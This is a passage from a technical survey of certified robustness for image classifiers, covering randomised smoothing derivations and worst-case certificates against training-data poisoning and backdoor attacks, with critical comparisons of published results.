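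Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks with between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters, ran the procedure 230 times, and checked each guarantee on 10,000 test images. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. The researchers trace many of the 19 violations to particular splits of the data. They count five unexplained violations among the remaining 180 runs, or 2.8%, which they consider close to the permitted 1%.

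Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding random noise to a fifth of the training images, rather than drawing new images from the data distribution. For MNIST that is 12,000 images, so they used each one about 82 times to reach 989,534 samples. If the noisy copies add no information about new images, the sample counts as 12,000 draws, and the smallest $\varepsilon$ the formula allows is about 0.006. Dividing that by a $p_{\min}$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 61%, instead of 1%, on the share of confident inputs with too small a radius. The guarantee is also sensitive to shifts in the data. Under their version of the total-variation bound, a shift of 0.001 raises the 1% bound to 12%.

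### When the oracle is an attack

The theorem holds for any oracle, but the meaning of the radius depends on which oracle the tester uses. A verifier returns a distance within which no perturbation changes the class, so the guarantee covers every perturbation within that distance and only the inputs are sampled. The verifier in these experiments, auto_LiRPA, can understate a radius, which makes the result more conservative but still valid.

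An attack gives only an upper bound on the robust radius. With PGD as the oracle, the guarantee is that PGD will rarely find an adversarial example within the stated radius of a new input. It doesn't limit how often a stronger attack would find one.

Blohm and colleagues tested both CIFAR-10 architectures, including their largest network, only with PGD, so the evidence that the method scales to millions of parameters comes mostly from the weaker form of the guarantee. The largest network they checked with the verifier had 1.7 million parameters, and each run took about four hours. In their results, 78 of 80 runs with the verifier were consistent with the guarantee, compared with 133 of 150 with PGD. The two groups used different networks and different values of $\varepsilon$, so the oracle may not explain the gap. They also measured each group's test images with that group's oracle, so a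 consistent run with PGD doesn't show that the radius withstands other attacks.

### Noise that the defender adds

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, then uses random samples to guarantee $g$'s prediction against every perturbation in a ball. For an input $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to $x + e$, where $e$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn independently for each pixel. The guarantee depends only on how likely $f$ is to return each class under this noise, so $f$ can be a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the largest radius that can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

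Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and $f$ returns A for noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p > 1/2$. An attacker shifts $x$ by a distance $\delta$ in some direction. The smoothed classifier still returns A if $f$ returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of the shifted input. Since $f$ is unknown, the proof uses the classifier with the same $p$ whose probability of returning A would fall the most under the shift.

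Let $z$ be the position of a noisy copy along the attacker's direction, measured from $x$. The shift makes a copy at $z$ more or less likely by the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2z\delta - \delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows with $z$. The worst classifier therefore assigns A to the copies with the smallest $z$, because they lose the most probability. It returns A exactly when $z \le t$, for some threshold $t$. Any other classifier with the same $p$ gives up some of these points in exchange for points further along, and keeps more probability after the shift.

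Write $\Phi(u)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $u$. The threshold must satisfy $\Phi(t/\sigma) = p$, so $t = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. After the shift the noise is centred at $\delta$, and the probability of A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\delta}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds $1/2$ exactly when the expression in brackets is positive, which gives the certified radius

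$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the worst classifier with that $p$ fails just beyond $R$. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. The earlier example with $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -2$ and $x = (1, 1)$ had a radius of 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p$ is $\Phi(2) = 0.977$, and $R = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

For a neural network, the tester has to estimate $p$. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class and 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence limit for its probability. If there are more than two classes, they assign all remaining probability to the runner-up, so the formula stays the same. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $f$ returns class A for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. At 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.989, and the radius is $0.25 \times 2.29 \approx 0.57$ in $\ell_2$. No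 perturbation smaller than this changes the class that $g$ returns.

The statistics are the same as for Taheri and colleagues, but the conclusion is stronger. If 1,800 noisy copies of an image all receive the same class, the calculation that gave Taheri and colleagues an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0051 gives $p \ge 0.9949$ at the same confidence, and therefore a worst-case radius of $2.57\,\sigma$. Random sampling is enough for this worst-case guarantee because the prediction is a majority vote over that noise, and a shift of size $\delta$ can change the vote by at most a known amount. The accuracy of a model trained on poisoned data has no such relation to the tester's sample.

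### The price of smoothing

The certificate applies to the smoothed model $g$, not to the original model $f$. Suppose $f$ returns the correct class everywhere except at $x$ itself. Noisy copies of $x$ never land exactly on $x$, so $g$ is correct there at any radius, but $f$ misclassifies $x$ even without an attack. A company that certifies $g$ but deploys $f$ therefore has no guarantee.

The smoothed model is also slower and less accurate. $f$ must classify heavily noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues train it on such images. In their 2019 results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, more noise allowed larger radii at the cost of accuracy:

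| $\ell_2$ radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

With a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value across the full brightness range, or 1,000 values by 8 out of 255 levels each.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force an abstention, even inside the certified radius, by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied.

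Sample size also limits the radius. If all $N$ copies agree, the lower limit for $p$ is $\beta^{1/N}$, so the radius cannot exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\beta^{1/N})$. This maximum is $3.8\,\sigma$ for 100,000 copies and $\beta = 0.001$, and reaching $5\,\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies. Each certificate also has a chance of at most $\beta$ of being false, so certifying 10,000 images with $\beta = 0.001$ could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

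Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, tries to get larger radii from the same samples by tightening the confidence limits. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises by less than 6% in relative terms at radii up to 2.5, but at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5 Liang reports 53.8% where the standard method has zero. This is hard to reconcile with the limit on the radius, which applies to any choice of confidence interval. A classifier with $p$ equal to $\beta^{1/N}$ produces $N$ agreeing copies with probability $\beta$, so any method that certified a larger radius than this $p$ allows whenever all $N$ copies agree would be wrong too often.

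### Certified inputs can still be adversarial

Even a correct worst-case radius may give less protection than it seems to. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class stays the same, but it doesn't show that this class is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the model calls it a dog, the model may certify "dog" with a large radius. Even a useless classifier that gives every input the same class has an unlimited radius everywhere.

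The certificate still helps if the user knows the limit on how far the attacker can move an image. Suppose that limit is 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6. The original image is then within that radius and would have received the same class, so the attack did not change the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant for an attacker with a known limit in the certified norm. Their objection applies fully when the limit is unknown or the attacker uses another kind of change, such as a rotation.

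Changing the norm can greatly weaken a guarantee. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level out of 255. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ size 0.5 spread evenly over all the values changes each one by that amount.

Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the radii learns where adversarial examples cannot be, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. To those who reply that partial protection is better than none, they argue that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences. This criticism is about how people present certificates and doesn't affect the mathematics. It applies even more to sampled guarantees that leave out rare perturbations, because their radii look the same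 as radii that cover every perturbation.

| Guarantee | Drawn at random | Covered in the worst case | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC robustness in a ball | Perturbations of one input | Nothing | An attacker can find the rare failures |
| PAC-model robustness | Perturbations of one input | The fitted affine model over the whole ball | The network may depart from the fitted model |
| Tower robustness | Inputs and one neighbour of each | Nothing | An average, which can hide weak inputs |
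| Global robustness with a verifier | Inputs | All perturbations up to the radius, for most confident inputs | Verification is slow for large networks |
| Global robustness with an attack | Inputs | Nothing beyond what the attack finds | A stronger attack may succeed at a smaller radius |
| Randomised smoothing | Noise that the defender adds | All $\ell_2$ perturbations of one input up to the radius | Applies only to the smoothed model |

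## Worst-case certificates against poisoned training data

A worst-case guarantee against poisoning covers every training set that an attacker could produce within stated limits. These limits are necessary because someone who can rewrite the whole training set can teach the model anything. They can apply to the number of changed points, the size of each change, or both. Test runs alone cannot establish the guarantee, because they can miss a rare harmful dataset. The certifier also needs to know how training responds to changes in the data, and can find out either by building a learner in which each training point has limited influence or by analysing every update of a known algorithm.

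### Voting over separate parts of the data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into $k$ parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. A hash function assigns each point to a part. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values modulo $k$. The assignment must depend only on the point itself, because if it depended on the point's position in the file, inserting one image at the front would move all the others. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort each part and fix the random seed.

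Inserting or deleting one point changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Let $n_A$ be the number of votes for the winning class and $n_B$ the number for a rival. In the worst case, each of $b$ insertions or deletions moves a vote from A to B. Class A still wins if

$$n_A - b > n_B + b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b < \frac{n_A - n_B}{2}.$$

If ties go to A, $b$ may also equal half the gap. With several rivals, the certificate is the smallest value over all of them.

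Suppose eight of 11 models vote "cat" and three vote "dog". After two insertions or deletions of training images, the vote is at worst 6 to 5, and after three it could be 5 to 6, so the certificate covers two such changes. That is enough for only one modified image, because modifying an image counts as deleting the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in a different part of the training data.

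The certificate involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty. It works with any deterministic base learner and any attack, but each model trains on little data. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. This requires a lead of about 1,000 votes, and therefore at least that many models, each trained on an average of no more than 60 images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to learn from small samples, they reach only nine insertions or deletions, enough to cover four modified images out of 50,000.

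If the attacker can change only labels, every model can train on all the training images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part of the training set. With this version, Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the test images against more than 600 label changes on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

EnsembleCert, the 2026 method mentioned earlier, gets larger certificates for label changes because it doesn't assume that altering one point can always change a model's vote.

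### Random bags

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use random subsets, or bags, instead of fixed parts. Each model trains on $s$ examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the $n$ training examples. Suppose an attacker modifies $b$ of them. A bag contains none of the modified examples with probability

$$q = \left(1 - \frac{b}{n}\right)^{s}.$$

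Such bags are equally likely with clean and poisoned data, and they produce the same models. The attacker can therefore influence only a share $1-q$ of the models. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a model trained on a random bag of clean data predicts the leading class and the runner-up. The first can fall by at most $1-q$ and the second can rise by at most $1-q$, so the prediction stays the same if

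$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-q).$$

For MNIST, with 60,000 training images, bags of 100 images, and 100 modified images, $1-q$ is 0.154. A lead of 31 percentage points is then enough, so 66% against 34% would qualify. Jia and colleagues also prove that certifying more changes requires an assumption about the base learner.

In practice, the defender trains a limited number of models and computes confidence bounds for $p_A$ and $p_B$. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, but the only randomness is in the bags, which the defender draws. As with randomised smoothing at test time, the attack can be anything within the limit. In 2020, Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST with 100 training examples modified, deleted or inserted, using 1,000 models and bags of 100 examples. Three earlier certified defences had a certified accuracy of 0% under the same attack, even on an easier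 task with only the digits 1 and 7.

These certificates for single predictions also bound accuracy on the whole test set, by the counting described earlier. Subject to the confidence level, accuracy can't fall below 91.1% under any permitted attack, so the objection of Taheri and colleagues to pointwise certificates is weaker here. The certificates are more limited by the number of changed points they can cover. A lead can never exceed 1, so $q$ must be above one half. For bags of 100, this allows at most 414 modified images, or 0.69% of the training set. Halving the bag size doubles this limit but leaves each model with only 50 examples.

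Levine and Feizi state that their median certificates are larger than those from bagging. The order may be reversed for modified images, because they count each modification twice, so their figure of just over 500 covers about 250 modified images. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) later found in *BagFlip* that bagging certified 61% of MNIST test images against changes to 0.53% of the training images, or about 318 images.

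### Noise in the training data

Votes over parts or bags ignore how much each point changes, so brightening one pixel counts the same as replacing the whole image. A defender can account for the size of the changes by adding noise to the training data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats training and prediction as a single function whose inputs are the training features, the labels and the test example. Randomised smoothing then applies to this function as it does to an ordinary classifier. The resulting guarantee covers attacks that change a limited number of features and labels.

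Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, use Gaussian noise instead. They add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature in the training set, train a model, and repeat this many times. The models then vote. Let $d_i$ be the change that the attacker makes to training point $i$. The vote on a test input stays the same if

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2^2} \;<\; R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

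With two classes, the right-hand side becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, the same radius as for smoothing at test time. The only difference is that the input is now the whole training set.

The radius limits the combined change to all points. If the attacker changes $b$ points by the same amount, each change must be smaller than $R/\sqrt{b}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p_A = 0.99$, $R$ is 2.33, so the attacker may change one image by up to 2.33 in $\ell_2$, 100 images by 0.23 each, or all 60,000 MNIST images by 0.0095 each. Levine and Feizi report that the largest RAB certificate on a two-digit version of MNIST with 13,007 images was 2. If the attacker spreads that change evenly over every pixel of every image, each pixel can change by about a sixth of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale.

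RAB is designed for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training images and later adds it to a test image. Its certificate compares two models on the same test image, one trained with the patterns and one without. Both models are trained on any labels the attacker changed, so the certificate doesn't cover the effect of wrong labels.

In the conference version, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023) write that certification requires control of the training process and upper bounds on the size of the pattern and the number of poisoned points. Taheri and colleagues criticise the need to know the number of poisoned points, but the combined radius $R$ doesn't depend on it. A user needs the number only to convert $R$ into a limit per point, and can do so for any number of points.

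### Limiting both the number and the size of changes

In BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues draw a bag, then randomly change some of the pixel values and labels in it. A bag that contains a poisoned image may still be usable, because this noise may hide the attacker's change. They assume the attacker can change at most $b$ training images, and only up to a set number of pixels in each.

BagFlip's advantage over bagging depends on how many pixels the attacker can change. With one pixel per image and 1% of the MNIST training images poisoned, BagFlip certifies 46% of the test images, while bagging certifies none. If the attacker can change eight or more pixels per image, bagging does better. BagFlip's noise also reduces clean accuracy from 94.5% to 90.7%. Against backdoors, BagFlip certifies 92% of test images on a two-digit version of MNIST with 3% of the training images poisoned, while RAB certifies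 none even at 1.5%. On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, BagFlip's certified radius for backdoor attacks is almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a certificate applies whether the user's dataset is clean or already poisoned. A user with a suspicious dataset can certify that the prediction would have been the same if an attacker had not tampered with up to $b$ of its points.

BagFlip counts changed pixels, so it cannot use a limit on the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ size of each change. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, close this gap by setting separate limits on the number of changed training points, the change to each point's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input. The attacker can replace points but not insert or delete them. Their method also exactly reproduces the BagFlip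 certificates and the bagging certificates for modified points.

The simplest form of their bound shows how the two limits work together. Suppose the attacker modifies $b$ training images by up to $\delta$ each in $\ell_2$, and the defender draws bags of $s$ images and adds Gaussian noise to them. A bag with $i$ modified images differs from its clean version by at most $\delta\sqrt{i}$ in total. Under the noise, the attacker can then change the probability of any prediction by at most $2\Phi(\delta\sqrt{i}/2\sigma) - 1$. Averaging over the number of modified images in a bag gives

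$$\tau = \sum_{i=0}^{s} \binom{s}{i}\left(\frac{b}{n}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{b}{n}\right)^{s-i}\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{i}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

and the prediction stays the same if the lead exceeds $2\tau$. For unlimited changes, the expression in square brackets is 1 for every $i \ge 1$, and $\tau$ becomes the $1-q$ of plain bagging.

In the MNIST example with 100 modified images and bags of 100, plain bagging required a lead of 0.31. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, $\tau$ is 0.107, so a lead of 0.21 is enough. At $\delta = 2$, the required lead rises to 0.29. In Rose and Oprea's experiments with this noise level, the certified number of poisoned images is likewise much larger than for bagging at $\delta = 1$, but almost the same at $\delta = 2$. More noise would hide larger changes but also make the images harder to learn from.

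Bagging improves on RAB because most poisoned images never enter a given bag. If an attacker changes 2% of 13,007 images by 1 each, the combined change is $\sqrt{260} \approx 16$. A bag of 100 contains about two of those images, which gives a combined change of 1.4, so the defender needs much less noise. For backdoor attacks of this size on two digits of MNIST, Rose and Oprea certify more than 45% of the test images when 2% of the training images are corrupted. They report that RAB offers nothing useful beyond 0.5%. Their method still takes a lot of computation because it needs 10,000 models for each MNIST configuration and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

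### Bounds on every reachable parameter

The methods so far protect a vote rather than the single model that a developer would normally train. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, the 2024 paper by Sosnin and co-authors, keeps the ordinary training algorithm. Its method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and the resulting box contains every parameter vector an attacker could produce. At each update, the method bounds the gradient over all parameters in the box and all permitted data, then uses those bounds to enlarge the box. If every model in the final box gives a test input the same class, no permitted attack can change that prediction.

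The certifier has to know the architecture, the loss, the learning rate and the limits on the attacker. The guarantee is worst-case and requires no repeated training, but Taheri and colleagues note that the bounds tend to loosen as training progresses.

The one-parameter model from earlier shows why. Written as a gradient step, its update is

$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) - 0.1\,\big(\theta(t) - m\big),$$

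where the attacker can set the mean $m$ anywhere within $\delta$ of 0.5. The two occurrences of $\theta(t)$ are the same number, so a deviation from 0.5 shrinks by a tenth at every step. Plain interval arithmetic treats them as two separate numbers that may lie at opposite ends of the interval. If the interval extends $h$ to either side of 0.5, its new half-width is $1.1\,h + 0.1\,\delta$ instead of $0.9\,h + 0.1\,\delta$. The error feeds into the next step and grows exponentially.

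Suppose training starts at exactly 0.5 and thresholds within 0.1 of 0.5 are safe. The radii are then:

| Training steps | True robust radius | Radius from plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.114 | 0.017 |
| 40 | 0.101 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.000007 |

Rewriting the update as $0.9\,\theta(t) + 0.1\,m$ fixes the problem here, but there is no such simple fix for a neural network. A box also contains combinations of parameter values that no training run reaches, and the bounds on the next update must cover them. Sosnin and co-authors use convex relaxations, which give tighter bounds than plain intervals, but any looseness in the bounds at one step still enlarges the box for the next.

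For extremely wide networks, a certifier can avoid following the training updates. Training such a network is equivalent to fitting a simpler model called a kernel machine, and finding the worst poisoning becomes an optimisation problem that a solver can handle. Rose and Oprea list work from 2025 and 2026 that applies this approach to graph neural networks, including attacks on labels. Taheri and colleagues object that the approach applies only to infinitely wide networks and that the certifier must know which points are corrupt.

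### The comparison with RAB

Taheri and colleagues compare their certified radii with RAB's under backdoor attacks. A dash means that RAB certified no radius at that accuracy.

| Dataset and norm | Corrupted fraction | Certified accuracy | Empirical radius | RAB | Taheri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 15% | 90% | 0.08 | – | 0.08 |
| | | 80% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
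| | | 60% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 10% | 80% | 0.09 | – | 0.06 |
| | | 60% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | | 40% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 10% | 50% | 0.05 | – | 0.04 |
| | | 40% | 0.09 | – | 0.07 |
| | | 30% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Taheri and colleagues conclude that their method consistently gives larger and tighter radii. Their radii are larger, but they don't measure the same thing as RAB radii. A RAB radius covers every change to the training features within the limit, including attacks nobody has tried. Their radius covers most scenarios drawn from one backdoor attack at one corrupted fraction, so it can exceed the true robust radius. One would therefore expect it to be larger even if both methods worked perfectly on the same model.

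The models also differ. RAB certifies a vote among models trained on noisy data, whereas Taheri and colleagues certify an ordinary model without added noise. The noise in RAB lowers accuracy before any attack takes place. This may explain some of the dashes, because a vote that is right on only 85% of clean images has no radius at 90%.

The meaning of RAB's 0.10 on MNIST is also unclear. Corrupting 15% of the training set means changing 9,000 images. Changing every pixel of one image by 0.10 is a change of 2.8 in $\ell_2$ norm, and doing so to 9,000 images is a combined change of $2.8 \times \sqrt{9000} \approx 266$. With 1,000 models and 99.9% confidence, RAB could certify this only with a noise level $\sigma$ of about 108, on images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. RAB's uniform-noise version would need to draw noise from an interval about a million wide. Therefore 0.10 cannot be a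 RAB guarantee against every $\ell_\infty$ attack of that size on 9,000 images.

It may refer to a pattern of only a few pixels, or to far fewer images. Taheri and colleagues report neither the noise level nor how they converted RAB's combined radius into a limit per image. They also give no $\varepsilon$ for their own radii in this comparison, and their list of experimental settings omits these MNIST and SVHN configurations.

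A fairer comparison would fix the number of poisoned images, the norm and the required accuracy, then report RAB's worst-case radius alongside the smallest perturbation at which a strong attack breaks each model. Rose and Oprea's method would be a stronger baseline than RAB because it can use limits on both the number of changed images and the size of each change.

### Targeted attacks and the corrupted fraction

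Bagging and partition aggregation certify robustness only when a small fraction of the training data is corrupted, and learning theory shows that this limit is partly unavoidable. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker knows the test input and poisons the training set for that input alone. If the attacker can replace a fixed fraction of the training points, PAC learning is impossible no matter how much data the learner collects.

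Suppose the inputs fall into 20 equally likely groups. All inputs in a group have the same label, 0 or 1, and the label of one group reveals nothing about the others. About 5% of the training points belong to the same group as the test input, so an attacker who may replace 6% of the training points can replace all of these with copies that have the opposite label. The learner then receives exactly the data an honest source would have provided if the group's true label were the opposite one, so any prediction it makes is wrong in one of the two cases. More data doesn't help, because the attacker can still replace 6% of a larger training set. For a smaller fixed fraction, the same argument works with more groups.

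Learning becomes possible if the corrupted fraction tends to zero as the dataset grows. For example, suppose the attacker may replace $\sqrt{n}$ of $n$ points, and the learner splits the data by position into $10\sqrt{n}$ parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. With a million points, there are 10,000 parts of 100 points each, and the attacker can change at most 1,000 votes, or a tenth of them. The vote can then go wrong only on inputs for which at least 40% of the models would have erred without the attack. If the models have an average error of 2%, such inputs make up at most $0.02/0.4 = 5\%$ of the total. As $n$ grows, each part also grows, so for any rule that is learnable from clean data, the error rates of the models and the vote both tend to zero.

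This limit does not rule out a robust radius that holds for every corrupted fraction, because the two results assume different attacks. In the impossibility argument, the attacker replaces points and can give them new labels. Taheri and colleagues let the attacker move each point's features by at most $\delta$ but not change its label. They also measure accuracy over a whole test set, and the attacker must use the same poisoned dataset for all of it. In the example with 20 groups, an attacker who relabels 6% of the points can overturn the majority label in at most two groups, so a learner that follows the majority is still 90% accurate.

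Small changes can be harmless even if they affect every point. Suppose the 20 groups are single locations at least 1 apart, and the learner gives each test input the label of the nearest training point. If the attacker moves every training point by up to 0.1, points from the correct group stay within 0.1 of the test input and all others are at least 0.9 away. The classifier makes no errors at a corrupted fraction of 1, and the same holds for any $\delta$ below 0.5. Above 0.5, the attacker can push the correct points away and pull in points with the other label from a group at distance 1, which has the same effect as replacing the correct points.
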